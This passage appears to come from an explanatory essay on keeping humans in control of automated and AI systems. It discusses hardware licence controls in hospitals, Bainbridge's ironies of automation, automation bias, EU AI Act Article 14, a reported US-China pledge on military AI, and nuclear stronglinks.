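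| An AI chip stops when its licence expires | A calculation finishes late, or a hospital loses a vital system |

Some American weapons have the self-damaging feature, which needs no human decision. Automating it makes sense because waiting for permission could let a thief get past the lock. The damage is irreversible, but a mistake would ruin one weapon at most.

The hospital case is harder because an emergency department can't wait for its scans, whereas a missile can sit safely in its silo for years. Suppose a hospital uses licensed chips to find bleeding in emergency brain scans, and a network fault delays the next licence. The chips would stop computing only because they had no valid licence, but for a patient who needs a diagnosis within the hour, the effect would be the same as if somebody had switched the system off.

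Designers therefore have to consider what situation a refusal creates and how long people can safely stay in it. A regulator could give hospitals longer licences, or let existing services continue while blocking new training runs. The hospital could also keep enough radiologists on duty to read scans without the system. But longer licences would weaken the control, because a smuggler could pose as a hospital to get one.

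### People left with the rare cases

If a machine handles all the routine decisions, a person has to deal with the unusual ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators get little practice at controlling the process, yet have to take over when something has gone wrong and the task is hardest.

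People are also poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. This problem differs from approval fatigue, which comes from too many requests. Operators also can't easily check a computer's decisions when it makes them faster than they can follow or uses more information than they can handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

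Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he knew how often the system failed. Unlike many such operators, he was an engineer who had spent weeks fixing faults in the main computer, and he was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. A more reliable system would have raised fewer false alarms, but its officers would have had less reason to question the ones that remained.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to address this by requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, and stop it in a "safe state". For the hospital, that last requirement means deciding in advance what happens to patients when the system stops. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. When a system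 identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU planned to apply these requirements from August 2026 but postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as lifts.

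Telling overseers about automation bias is a weak remedy by itself, since people can know about a bias and still have it. Practice with realistic failures would probably help more. A company could insert known errors into a system's output and measure how many its reviewers catch. The requirement for two people to confirm a match is stronger, because it can block an action even if one of them isn't paying attention, though both could still accept the same convincing mistake.

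### A promise to keep people involved

The AI Act does not cover systems that serve only military purposes. In November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding with China on such systems (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

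China's account was broader, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

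The promise's effect would depend on the details. An officer is "involved" even if they have only ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system, or approve 500 targets a day. Bessent's wording also doesn't specify which military actions count as major.

Each government could build part of the promise into its own weapons. In modern American warheads, one of the two stronglinks opens only for a signal that represents human intent. The weapon can't store that signal, so a person has to enter it. If the armed forces also kept the signal and the launch codes out of reach of every AI system, an AI could recommend a nuclear strike but not carry one out. An officer might still follow a bad recommendation, and the other country could not easily check where the codes were.
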